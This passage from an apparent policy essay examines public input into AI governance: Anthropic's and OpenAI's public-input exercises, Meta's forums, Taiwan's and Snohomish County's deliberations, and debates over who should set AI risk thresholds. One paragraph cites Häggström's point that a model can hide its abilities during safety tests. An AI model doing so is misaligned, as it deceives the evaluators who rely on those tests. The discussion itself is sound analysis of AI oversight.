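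The sceptical view is stronger on what happens after a panel makes its proposals. The Spanish authorities mostly carried out proposals they already liked, and Pfeffer found that governments often used assemblies to advertise existing policies. Officials may do this without intending to deceive anyone, because even those who sincerely want advice may think the sensible proposals are the ones they were already planning.

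Pfeffer and Newig argue that reformers should accept some political self-interest, because a panel that no politician wants to use is unlikely to affect anything. Irish politicians, for example, used a citizens' assembly to help them deal with abortion when many of them thought the law had to change but feared a backlash from voters. A sponsor's self-interest is much less of a problem if the sponsor commits itself publicly before it knows the panel's answer, as Moon's government did.

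## What AI companies and governments have done with public input

Unlike South Korea's government, none of the companies and governments in the cases below promised in advance to accept what the public told them about AI. None of the exercises set a limit on risk, but Anthropic and OpenAI each changed some of the rules for how their models behave and credited public input. In the other cases, either no change is documented or a change followed but its link to the public input is unclear.

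### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its models with Constitutional AI, a method in which a grader model judges which of two replies better fits a written principle, and training then favours that kind of reply. Anthropic's employees had written the list of principles, known as a constitution. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, according to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*. They had no briefing and did not talk to each other, so the exercise was closer to an open-ended survey than a citizens' panel.

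The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant, duplicate or technically infeasible, which left 275. Polis had identified two groups of participants with different opinions, and the organisers kept only statements with enough support in both. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for the grader. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that two Anthropic employees and two people from the Collective Intelligence Project did this work together. About half of the ideas in the public's version overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, but the public's version put more weight on balanced information and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

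Unusually, Anthropic then tested whether the public's text changed a model. It trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people who used them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions that Anthropic measured, especially disability and physical appearance. However, Anthropic had trained both models on the same prompts, which it thinks was probably a mistake because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of them. A company could therefore adopt a public rule in good faith without the rule having much effect on the model.

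Anthropic kept its own constitution for its products, but in March 2024 it reported in its documentation for the Claude 3 models that it had added a principle from the experiment encouraging respect for disability rights. This is good evidence that the public's input was used, because Anthropic already had a written constitution and the experiment had shown where the public's version differed. The change was very small compared with everything else in the public's version that was missing from Anthropic's.

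*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI, but warns that it involves a kind of majority rule. Requiring support in both opinion groups offers some protection against this, but it also removed the questions on which people disagreed most. For example, the organisers left out a statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The same method would be a poor way to set a risk threshold. If one group would accept a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and the other only 1 in a million, neither number would have support in both groups, and the constitution would contain no limit.

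### OpenAI's grants and its survey of model behaviour

OpenAI also began in 2023, when it granted $100,000 to each of ten teams developing ways to gather democratic input on AI. The teams mostly built and tested methods, so the grants gave OpenAI few specific rules to adopt or reject. Their clearest result was OpenAI's announcement in early 2024 that it would set up a team to continue the work, which it calls "collective alignment".

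In February, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) said that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some changes to the Model Spec, the document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. In August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) described a study in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four possible replies and explained their choice. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, which the participants did not read, and looked for differences between the two rankings.

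OpenAI's ranking model, which applied the rules in the Model Spec, agreed with people about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted pairs of replies, random guessing would have produced 50% agreement, so 80% is three-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Some of the agreement may come from the model's earlier training and not from the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that it had previously trained the model on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules.

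Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposals, and OpenAI reviewed these internally. It adopted some, deferred others, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives an example of each:

- OpenAI adopted a clarification of its rules on political content.
- It deferred a change on erotica.
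- It declined to let its models produce political content tailored to particular audiences.

OpenAI's reasons for caution about political content are worth taking seriously. Participants compared replies to one prompt at a time, and a message written to persuade a single voter may look harmless. The prompts could not show the danger of someone sending millions of such messages. A panel that discussed the whole policy, with experts on both sides, could have considered this danger. OpenAI accepts that its participants did not weigh trade-offs between principles and that more consequential changes need more deliberation. It also never asked participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant.

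The Model Spec is a hierarchy of rules, and OpenAI warns that it is less likely to adopt public proposals about higher-level rules. Neither developers nor users can override the rules at the top, which include many of the strictest safety rules. Public input is therefore least likely to change the parts of the document that matter most to catastrophic risk. This caution is sensible because a mistake there could do more damage, but it means that the survey's influence on milder rules is weak evidence that OpenAI would let the public change a risk threshold.

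### Meta's forums

After Meta's 2023 forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* promised that the results would inform research and policy recommendations, which is too vague to check. In 2025 the lab announced a more useful commitment in *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. Meta would explain on its website how it was acting on the results and update the page throughout the year. The lab would also hold calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them what Meta had done in response.

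Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated on 17 March 2026, lists two main findings. Participants supported AI agents that remember past conversations, provided there was transparency and user control, and they preferred agents adapted to their culture or region. Meta calls these findings a "helpful perspective" and adds that AI will become more tailored to the individual, but it does not name any product or policy it changed as a result.

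Meta may have made changes that it did not list there, and the participants may have heard about some of them on the calls, but outsiders can't credit the company for those. Even if Meta had announced a new memory feature and cited the forum, that would be weak evidence of the forum's influence, because Meta already wanted to build personalised AI. Stronger evidence would be a feature that Meta had planned but then dropped or restricted because participants objected.

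### Taiwan's anti-fraud law

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs commissioned a deliberative poll on how large online platforms should use AI to protect the accuracy of information. On 23 March 2024, 447 people met online in 44 small groups, 12 of which consisted of people who worked in digital jobs. The ministry had recruited the participants by texting 200,000 random numbers. It promised to treat their views as "important references" for AI policy, which did not oblige it to adopt them.

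Taiwan's cabinet approved a package of anti-fraud measures on 9 May, less than seven weeks after the poll, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024). The package required large foreign platforms that sell advertising to help identify and remove fraudulent content or face heavy fines. The resulting law, the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, came into force on 31 July, and in September the ministry named four foreign companies that had to comply, according to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*.

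The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* presents the bill as matching the views of the public and of AI companies, whose representatives the ministry had met on 17 April. It cites in particular a rule requiring advertisers to disclose deepfakes, which are realistic images or recordings of people made with AI.

This match is less impressive than it looks, because participants' views varied so much that almost any law would have matched some of them. Some wanted platforms to regulate themselves, and others wanted strict government standards and large fines. Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, reports that about 85% supported stronger self-regulation by large platforms. They may also have wanted legislation, but this result doesn't show that they did. The closest match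 is with the 89% who wanted platforms to use technology to identify AI-generated content. Support for this was only 2.6 points higher than before the discussion, so the government could have learned much the same from an ordinary survey.

Pressure for regulation also came from elsewhere. Lo (2024), a legal scholar, called in the *Taipei Times* in April for European-style rules to control online fraud. IORG's *Taiwan Counters FIMI* describes two broader bills on digital services that had failed in 2018 and 2022, so the idea of regulating platforms was years older than the poll. The act is also mainly about fraud, whereas the poll was about accurate information in general. Later changes also concerned fraud, such as the tougher penalties that legislators passed in December 2025 (Focus Taiwan's *Legislative Yuan passes law amendments to increase fraud penalties* (2025)).

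The poll may have reassured ministers that the public would support them, as the Brussels panel did for transport officials. To show that the poll changed the law, someone would need a draft from before 23 March without the deepfake rule, or an official's explanation of why the ministry added it.

### Snohomish County and Colorado

In 2025 journalists revealed that officials in Washington state were using ChatGPT to answer emails and draft policy. In response, Snohomish County supported a citizens' assembly on how its own government should use AI. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, the organisers posted 15,000 letters and 40 residents began work in May 2026. *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), by the local radio station KNKX, gives the number as 29. Most likely, 11 people left. A recommendation that the county not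 use AI to replace whole departments failed with 79% support. That fits 23 votes out of 29, one short of the required 80%, while no number of votes out of 40 rounds to 79%.

The assembly approved 35 recommendations, including human control of final decisions, disclosure when staff use AI to answer emails, and an oversight board of experts, residents and county employees. Facilitators limited discussion to the county's own use of AI, and members who wanted to address the environmental effects of data centres had to write their proposals in their own time. The organisers eventually added these proposals as an appendix. No county employees spoke to the assembly because the county executive wanted to protect the assembly's independence. Some members were dismayed to learn how many AI tools the county already used.

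A group of members proposed that the county stop using any AI system if an audit found an error rate above 15%, while others preferred 5%. This debate came closer to setting a risk threshold than anything in the companies' exercises. KNKX does not report whether either version passed.

An error rate doesn't measure how much harm each error does. If a system handles 1,000 cases, the two limits allow 150 and 50 errors. Fifty clumsy translations of a leaflet might be acceptable, but 50 wrong assessments of emergency calls could kill people. The members seem to have understood this, since they also wanted the oversight board to classify each system by risk, which would let the board set a different limit for each class. The debate shows that ordinary people can propose a numerical limit and argue about it after a few days of learning, although they were debating familiar public services rather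 than a catastrophe that has never happened.

The county council had passed a resolution promising to formally receive the recommendations. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* adds that the council agreed to respond to them, but AI helped write that article, and the National Civic League mentions only receiving them. Councilmember Jared Mead told Sanford (2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*) that the council probably couldn't adopt every proposal, but that it would be disappointing if members just filed them away.

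The council received the report on 8 July and recognised the assembly's work (Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*). New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, an invitation to an online event on 2 November with two of the councillors, describes the 35 recommendations but does not mention the council adopting any. It is too early to call the assembly a failure, because an invitation could easily omit any adoptions and a few months is not long for local legislation.

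The council approved an emergency pause on new data centres in June (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). It acted about two weeks before it received the assembly's report, and nothing connects its decision to the assembly, though someone comparing the assembly's appendix with county policy might count the pause as a success.

Stanford's poll on Colorado's AI law took place in October 2025, so it can't explain the legislature's vote in August 2025 to postpone the law from February to June 2026. Governor Jared Polis had asked for revisions when he signed the law in 2024, and technology companies had lobbied for them too. Even if a revision matched the poll's results, showing that the participants influenced it would therefore require some record, such as a legislator's testimony.

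### Which exercises changed something

| Exercise | Documented result | Outcome | Closest it came to a risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | One principle on disability rights | Partly changed | None, since it covered a chatbot's replies |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | A new research team | No traceable change to its rules | None, since most teams developed methods |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | Some proposals adopted, others deferred or declined | Partly changed | Limits on political persuasion, with no probability |
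| Meta's forum, 2024 | Published findings | No traceable change | Safeguards for personalised agents |
| Taiwan, 2024 | A law with no proven link to the poll | No traceable change | Suspending AI systems that damage the accuracy of information |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | Council received the report | No traceable change so far | An error limit of 15% or 5% |

No exercise counts as "changed", meaning that the sponsor adopted most of what the public asked for and would not have done so otherwise. The two partial successes required little sacrifice from their sponsors, just as the Spanish proposals that local authorities were most likely to carry out were cheap. A company can add a sentence about disability rights without delaying a product, and in Anthropic's experiment the public's principles did not make the model less helpful.

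### The dispute over company-run exercises

Companies have a reasonable case for asking the public about model behaviour. OpenAI argues that no single person or institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents public feedback as a way to help "keep humanity in control" of AI. Anthropic argues in a policy memo on its experiment that public input can make AI development more representative, accountable and transparent. CIP, its partner in the experiment, adds that the public can understand and change a written constitution, whereas the usual training methods leave values hidden in thousands of individual ratings.

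One practical argument for companies consulting the public is that they can change their rules within months, while legislation may take years. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) argues that discussions among diverse groups raise questions that a company's own staff would miss. Siu helps run Stanford's forums with Meta and so has an interest in their success, but also writes that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and wants policymakers to create institutions that encourage deliberation.

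Claudia Chwalisz heads DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes citizens' assemblies. In its *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, Chwalisz argues that the companies set the agenda, are not bound by the public's input, and use methods that fall short of established democratic standards. Chwalisz asks whether a process that a company commissions can ever provide real oversight of that company, or is a sophisticated way to look legitimate.

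For risk thresholds, the most damaging criticism is that the organisers set the agenda. OpenAI chose the prompts, and Meta chose questions about how agents should behave, not whether to release them. Anthropic let people write their own statements, but it had asked them to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", so someone who thought that Anthropic should not build a more powerful chatbot had no obvious place to say so. Governments also restrict the agenda, as the members in Snohomish who cared about data centres discovered, but voters can replace a county council that asks the wrong question.

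The companies' exercises were only advisory, as were those in Taiwan and Snohomish County, but advice can change decisions. The lack of binding force is a stronger objection when following the advice would cost the company money. A company with good intentions will accept a principle on disability, but it might need to have promised in advance to follow the public's advice before it would accept a limit that delays a release.

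Excluding people who know little about AI is a more serious flaw than using online-only formats, which Chwalisz criticizes. People can learn and change their minds online, as they did in Meta's 2023 forum. Anthropic invited only people who said they had recently discussed generative AI and read news about it, because some pilot participants had been confused and submitted statements unrelated to AI. Citizens' panels instead teach such people about the subject. A company that screens them out saves time but loses the views of many who don't use its products and may still bear the risk.

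Chwalisz sees more promise in local government, where researchers have documented over 150 examples of AI governance. Local officials are closer to the people affected and can test rules on a small scale. But while a county can decide whether its emergency call centre uses an AI tool, it has no power over how much risk the company that built the underlying model accepts on behalf of people elsewhere.

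Whether the companies' exercises are mainly for show depends on how the companies treat answers they don't like. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its data and disclosing that it had set aside some of the public's preferences. Anthropic also published its data, along with a long list of its own doubtful choices. These disclosures let critics check the companies' work. But neither company asked the public a question whose answer could have stopped a release.

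## Who counts as affected, and what would give their threshold authority

A company that wanted to let the public stop a release would have to decide which public to ask. Anthropic asked Americans, Meta began with four countries where it has many users, and OpenAI's survey reached 19 countries. A pandemic that began with an AI model's help could kill people in every country, including those nobody surveyed. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) describes a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to determine the principles that govern how AI behaves. A company doesn't gain that authority by publishing its rules.

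*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to define acceptable risk among the field's unsolved questions. It calls for affected members of the public to help answer it, but identifying those people is much harder.

### The all-affected principle

The usual starting point is the *all-affected principle*, which holds that everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to Roman law and note that many versions cover companies as well as governments. They illustrate it with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. Some places get milder weather and others get worse storms, so even a unanimous vote of Americans would not settle whether to go ahead.

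Arrhenius gives a harsher example in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*. The US government plans a nuclear test and lets its citizens vote on the site. Fallout from a test in the Nevada desert would harm only Americans, while fallout from one near the Mexican border would harm only Mexicans. A large majority votes for the border. If only citizens count, this decision is perfectly democratic. A national vote on how much pandemic risk to accept from AI would also leave out most of the possible victims.

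The principle has a serious difficulty, though, because who is affected often depends on the decision itself. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, imagines a choice where one option affects only A and the other affects only B. If only people who are actually affected may take part, nobody can tell whether to invite A or B until the choice has been made. Similarly, if a company releases a model, the people affected may include the victims of an attack. If it holds the model back, they may include patients who miss out on a life-saving drug that the model would have helped discover.

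One solution is to include everyone whom any option might affect. The philosopher Robert Goodin accepted that this would mean giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". Lagerspetz objects that people wanted the principle to draw boundaries between groups of voters, and this version draws none.

Goodin thought that including too many people would do no harm, because those with nothing at stake would vote at random and their votes would cancel out. But if a thousand affected people all vote no and a million others vote at random, the thousand still lose about 16% of the time. If 50.1% of the million vote yes, the thousand lose even when all of them vote no.

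Arrhenius has a better defence of the principle, as an ideal for judging practical arrangements rather than a method for drawing up a list of voters. Lagerspetz doubts that this helps much, because if the whole world can't vote, a vote in one country isn't necessarily the next best thing. Fung and Gray mention a more modest use of the principle, as an alarm for decisions that harm people who have no influence over them. This is probably its most valuable use for AI thresholds, since nobody has to work out how many votes each person should have.

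The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* defines as giving a say to everyone subject to a decision. Lagerspetz associates it with the growth of voting rights. Olympe de Gouges appealed to it during the French Revolution when she argued that if women could go to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the assembly. The principle is easier to apply because governments know roughly who has to obey their laws. But the Mexicans in Arrhenius's example don't have to obey American law, so the principle leaves out the people the test would harm.

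### From a hospital to a pandemic

When a hospital uses AI to rank emergency patients by urgency, the people affected mostly live nearby. A stricter limit on how often the tool may overlook a heart attack would cause more false alarms and longer waits for other patients, so the choice of limit changes who suffers. But few residents know in advance which kind of patient they will be. The hospital could therefore draw a panel from its own district.

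When an employer uses AI to screen job applications, the employer saves money and the applicants risk a wrongful rejection. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues that citizens must have the right to deliberate on the data, objectives and means of redress of AI systems, including those that shape access to loans and university places. The same argument applies to jobs. But assembling the applicants is difficult, because next year's haven't applied yet and some people won't apply if they expect the system to reject them.

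The errors may also fall unevenly. If the system wrongly rejects 14% of a minority who make up a tenth of the applicants, and 4% of everyone else, the overall rate is 5%. A panel of 50 that resembled the applicants would include five people from the minority, and the other 45 might approve a limit of 5%. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss whether people's votes should be proportionate to how much a decision affects them. Each minority member would then get 3.5 votes for every one held by the others, but their 17.5 votes in total would still lose to 45. A separate limit for each group would protect the minority better.

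If a model makes a pandemic more likely, it affects people in every country and people not yet born. Lagerspetz points out that future people can't authorise anyone to speak for them, so they don't really participate even when someone does. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, argues that we can't affect people several generations from now, so the all-affected principle doesn't require us to involve them. Even if this settles who has a claim to take part, a panel would still have to decide how much it matters whether there are any future generations.

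### Consent to a risk that nobody can refuse

These differences weaken the comparison with medical patients, who take a risk for their own benefit and can refuse it. The hospital's neighbours are in a similar position to these patients, except that someone who arrives unconscious can't refuse the triage tool. Job applicants bear a risk for the employer's benefit, but can sometimes apply elsewhere. In the pandemic case, a majority that accepts the risk also imposes it on everyone who refuses.

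Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers. But even if three of the four people in the car agreed, the fourth could fairly demand to get out first, and nobody can opt out of a global catastrophe.

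Informed consent, the rule doctors follow, doesn't solve this problem. Häggström, drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, argues that if everyone had a veto, no project that affects many people could go ahead. Anything weaker would not be informed consent, because individuals could not opt out. Häggström instead wants collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it.

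Collective consent still needs a rule for combining people's views. Suppose a new model would speed up drug research but also help attackers. The drugs would benefit 60% of the world's people, whose yearly risk of death would rise by one in a million. The other 40% would get few of the drugs, and because their hospitals are worse, their yearly risk would rise by one in 100,000.

Under majority rule, the 60% could approve the release. This counts everyone equally and takes into account the patients who will die without the drugs if a model is blocked. However, the majority could approve one model after another while the same people bore most of the risk each time.

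A veto for the worst affected would prevent that. But the 40% could use it to block a model that raised their risk by only one in a billion, or to demand a large payment for their consent. Agreeing on who is worst affected would also be hard, since patients who need the drugs could say that a delay harms them most.

A third possibility is a limit that no reasonable person could reject. This idea comes from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which compares individuals' complaints instead of adding up benefits. Someone in the 40% could complain of facing ten times the risk for little in return. If the company could cheaply reduce that risk by paying for vaccines or for screening of DNA orders, it would be reasonable to reject a release without them. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) asks what the theory implies we owe people severely harmed by risky activities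 that greatly benefit society. Compensation might satisfy an injured survivor, but it can't help those who die, which is a reason to care more about the limit itself.

This test doesn't provide a voting procedure for resolving disagreements about what is reasonable. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2% chance of human extinction from AI, while half of the Australians in the SARA survey would refuse a 1% chance of catastrophe even for enormous benefits. The most workable arrangement is probably majority rule within fixed limits on the risk to any one person and on the total expected deaths. The majority would have to justify those limits to the people most at risk.

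### Whether a random sample can speak for everyone

Eight billion people can't hold a discussion, so a few have to act for the rest. Supporters of citizens' panels would choose those few by lot, because everyone then has an equal chance of selection and the panel resembles the population. Its members also learn about the issue, so their conclusion might be what everyone else would think if they had the same opportunity to learn.

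Giving everyone an equal chance of selection stops officials from picking their friends, but it is a weak source of authority, since a lottery to pick a dictator would also give everyone an equal chance. For a worldwide panel of 1,000, each person's chance would be one in eight million. Lafont and Urbinati, in *Why Citizens’ Assemblies should not have Decision-making Power*, ask why citizens would think it democratic for a few people to have power over them merely because anyone might have been chosen.

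Resemblance to the public is a better argument for a panel's authority, if panels achieve it. In a symposium introduced by Jane Mansbridge on Hélène Landemore's *Open Democracy*, which defends assemblies chosen by lot, Christopher Achen points out that 80% of the people drawn for Iceland's assembly declined to take part, as did more than 90% in Canada and the Netherlands. In some assemblies, well-educated people had more than double their proportional share of the seats. Landemore replies that quotas, payment and childcare reduce the bias, and that elected parliaments are far less representative. Her reply is fair on education and income, but quotas can't easily correct for interest in AI or trust in the organisers, which may affect people's views on risk more.

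The philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017) argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* that other people needn't defer to a panel even if it perfectly resembles the population. Deliberation is useful because it changes participants' minds, but then they no longer think like the public, which hasn't deliberated. Organisers therefore can't claim both that the panel thinks like the public and that it thinks better. Lafont also asks why a panel that is to be obeyed for its better judgement should resemble the public at all, since experts might judge better still.

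Disagreement within the panel adds to the problem. Suppose 60% of a panel would accept a yearly risk of one in 10,000 and 40% would not. The minority heard the same evidence and deliberated for just as long. People who weren't there could assume they had a 60% chance of siding with the majority only if they knew nothing about their own values. Lafont compares this to trusting campaign groups, since someone who trusts Oxfam on poverty can't also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite. To know whether to agree with the panel, people have to look at its reasons, and then they are relying on their own judgement rather than the panel's.

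Lafont would still use panels to advise. If a representative sample changes its mind once informed, a minority can use the result to challenge the prevailing view and reopen the debate. Lafont and Urbinati would also have panels review and improve citizens' proposals, then pass them to a parliament that must either discuss them or put them to a referendum.

Landemore wants assemblies chosen by lot to make laws. Her defence, which answers critics other than Lafont, largely compares them with elected politicians. She expects the assemblies to be closer to the public's preferences and to draw on more varied information. She credits Ireland's assembly with making possible a change in the abortion law that politicians had been afraid to make. Achen thinks the politicians were merely avoiding blame, because polls already showed a majority for change. Even if Achen is right about their motives,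 the assembly helped the majority get what it wanted.

Landemore also accepts that the system needs mass referendums to be legitimate, which brings her closer to Lafont, though they still disagree about who should make decisions between one referendum and the next. Lee (2024), in *Empowered Mini-Publics*, defends panels with binding power against Lafont, while others look for a compromise. Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, replies that no law will ever have everyone's full endorsement, and that people can take account of others' judgement without following it blindly. Bächtiger and Goldberg, in *Towards a More Robust, but Limited and Contingent Defence*, suggest that a panel's recommendations can be trustworthy signals for some citizens. Fishkin proposes involving far more of the public in deliberation, but admits that his plan would be elaborate and expensive.

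Lafont's objection is weaker against a panel on AI than against one that takes decisions away from voters. A few executives now set the thresholds, and most of the world's people did not choose those executives and cannot remove them. A random sample of people would have a better claim to influence than the executives do. But the sample's approval alone would not give a company the right to impose a risk on everyone else.

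### Where expertise comes in

Another objection is that most people know too little about AI to judge its risks. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues rated the public's input below that of the AI companies. The usual reply is that experts should estimate the risk and the public should decide whether to accept it. Lafont argues against binding panels, but she is not arguing for rule by experts, since in *A militant defence of democracy* she also rejects what she calls "expertocratic shortcuts".

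This works well for the triage tool. Engineers can measure how many heart attacks it misses, and local people can decide how many false alarms they would accept to miss fewer. It works less well for a catastrophe, because the estimate already contains value judgements. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive means 8,000 expected deaths. Including future generations, using Nick Bostrom's estimate of 10 million billion people, raises the figure to 10 billion. Two experts who agree on every fact about a model could therefore give a panel figures that differ by a factor of more than a million, depending on whether they count future generations.

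A threshold is also hard to apply when forecasters disagree. A 1% limit on the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 would permit the technology under the superforecasters' estimate from the 2022 tournament but forbid it under the AI experts' estimate. Lay people are badly placed to choose between the estimates, but if they leave the choice to the organisers, the organisers may determine the result.

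Häggström argues that if a model can hide its abilities during safety tests, testers can trust the results only by assuming that it isn't doing so. Häggström therefore thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model. Whether to place the burden of proof on them is a value judgement, but a sensible answer depends on how good the tests are.

Experts could give the panel several estimates from rival forecasters, some that count future generations and some that don't, and explain why they differ. The panel could then recommend which harms to count and how much uncertainty to tolerate, as well as a numerical threshold. It would still depend on experts to explain the evidence, but so do elected politicians, few of whom are biologists or engineers.

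### People who organise themselves

Some political scientists think research on AI and democracy relies too heavily on panels chosen by lot. In their view, it treats politics as a calm discussion between individuals with no stake in the outcome, and neglects the parties, unions and campaign groups through which people usually gain power. Unlike a panel, which disbands after a few days, an organised group can bargain for years, and its members may accept a defeat because they expect to win something later.

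Doctors and scientists at first dominated the debate about a new algorithm for allocating donated kidneys in the United States, but they had to include patients and donors' families, who had different ideas of fairness. It took ten years to reach a compromise that most of them could accept. The patients and families were clearly the affected public, and they had the motive and the time to master the technical details.

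Organised groups could play the same part for hiring systems, where unions and disability organisations already represent many of the people at risk. They are less promising for a pandemic, because the possible victims are scattered across the world, most don't know they are at risk, and future generations can't organise. The AI companies, by contrast, are few and have a lot of money at stake. A panel chosen by lot can include people no organisation represents, which is a good reason to use one alongside organised groups.

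### What legislatures can add

An elected legislature can turn a panel's limit into law and punish a company that exceeds it. It can also pay for measures that make a risk easier to justify, such as vaccines for the people most exposed, and revise the limit as the technology changes. A panel can recommend all of this but can't raise taxes or stop a release. Voters can remove legislators who choose badly. Lafont and Urbinati stress that voters have no such power over people chosen by lot, who have no mandate and don't stand for re-election.

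This difference matters because panel members may not see themselves as representing anyone. In Mansbridge's symposium, the law professor Ethan Leib notes that only 22 of the 150 members of France's climate convention claimed to speak for the public, while 35% said they spoke only for themselves. Leib would require members to take an oath and have other institutions supervise their work, as judges supervise juries.

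A permanent panel could revise a threshold too. Greene (2026), in *Lottocracy*, reviews a proposal by the philosopher Alexander Guerrero for 20 legislatures chosen by lot, each responsible for a single issue. One of them could presumably specialise in AI, and its members would not need donations to run for re-election. But if it set one limit and an elected parliament set another, someone would have to decide which prevailed. Landemore herself warns that adding such bodies without reducing the powers of elected ones could paralyse the system. For a risk threshold, it is safer for the panel to recommend a limit and for the legislature to adopt it or explain publicly why not.

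Legislatures answer only to voters in their own territory. The US Congress could make a panel's limit binding on American companies, but Kenyans would have no vote in the matter. An international panel could give some Kenyans a voice, and a treaty could give their parliament the right to refuse the limit for Kenya. But if Kenya refused, the treaty would protect its people only if the countries where companies build the models had agreed to be bound by the same limit.

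## How a citizens' panel could set an AI risk threshold, step by step

For a citizens' panel to set a usable limit on AI risk, someone has to decide what to ask the panel, what evidence to give it and who must respond to its answer. Recent proposals cover parts of this procedure, and the energy, medical and aviation cases offer examples to follow for much of the rest.

### Proposals for a citizens' role

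The idea of governing AI through randomly chosen citizens goes back at least to *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023). In September 2026, days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower progress, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposed a citizens' assembly to help set the pace. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

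Their argument is mainly about trust between rivals. They compare the AI race to a "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of two companies, racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. A company should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that its rival will too. Inspections could raise its confidence above 60%. But if racing ahead of a rival that has slowed down is worth 12, each company does better by racing whatever it expects its rival to do, so reassurance doesn't help.

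The chief executives' statements fit the stag hunt, but the US government may see the race differently. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) quotes an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, as saying, "We need to win this SI [superintelligence] race absolutely, and we are winning." An assembly could help rivals who already want to slow down, but it would have a much harder time persuading a government that wants to win.

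Landemore and Tang think reassurance requires verification and a witness all sides find credible. Outside evaluators can verify, but rivals have little reason to trust them if the companies hire the evaluators and write the thresholds. A threshold set by an independent panel would solve part of this problem, though it isn't obvious that the Chinese government would trust a panel of strangers.

*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) gives citizens a narrower role. An assembly would state society's values and risk tolerance, and later review whether institutions acted legitimately. It would not diagnose technical incidents, because that requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes dangerous information. Officials would choose how to respond to an emergency, within bounds that an assembly had helped set beforehand. This is a sensible division of labour,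 although an assembly cannot set bounds for emergencies that nobody has foreseen.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Democracy Levels framework, which ranks decision-making arrangements by how much power the public has. The ranking depends on who informs a decision, who specifies its content, who makes it, who starts the process and who controls its rules. The table applies the levels to a company's risk threshold.

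| Level | What happens to the threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company sets it alone |
| 1 | The company consults a panel when it likes and interprets the answer |
| 2 | The panel's limit takes effect unless the company vetoes or amends it under rules fixed beforehand |
| 3 | The panel's limit is binding if it is feasible |
| 4 | A set event, such as a planned release, automatically starts a binding panel |
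| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how panels meet |

Most AI exercises so far have been at level 1. South Korea's reactor panel came closest to level 3, because the government had promised to accept the result. Ovadya and colleagues warn against giving more power to a badly informed or unrepresentative panel, since this would bind the company to a poor decision.

The levels are based on the assumption that the public gains these powers in a fixed order, but level 2 could be combined with part of level 4. A planned release would automatically start a panel, and a legislature could still reject the panel's limit if it gave reasons. This would probably suit AI thresholds best, because companies couldn't avoid the panel and elected politicians would remain responsible for the final limit.

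### The mandate, the sample and the briefing

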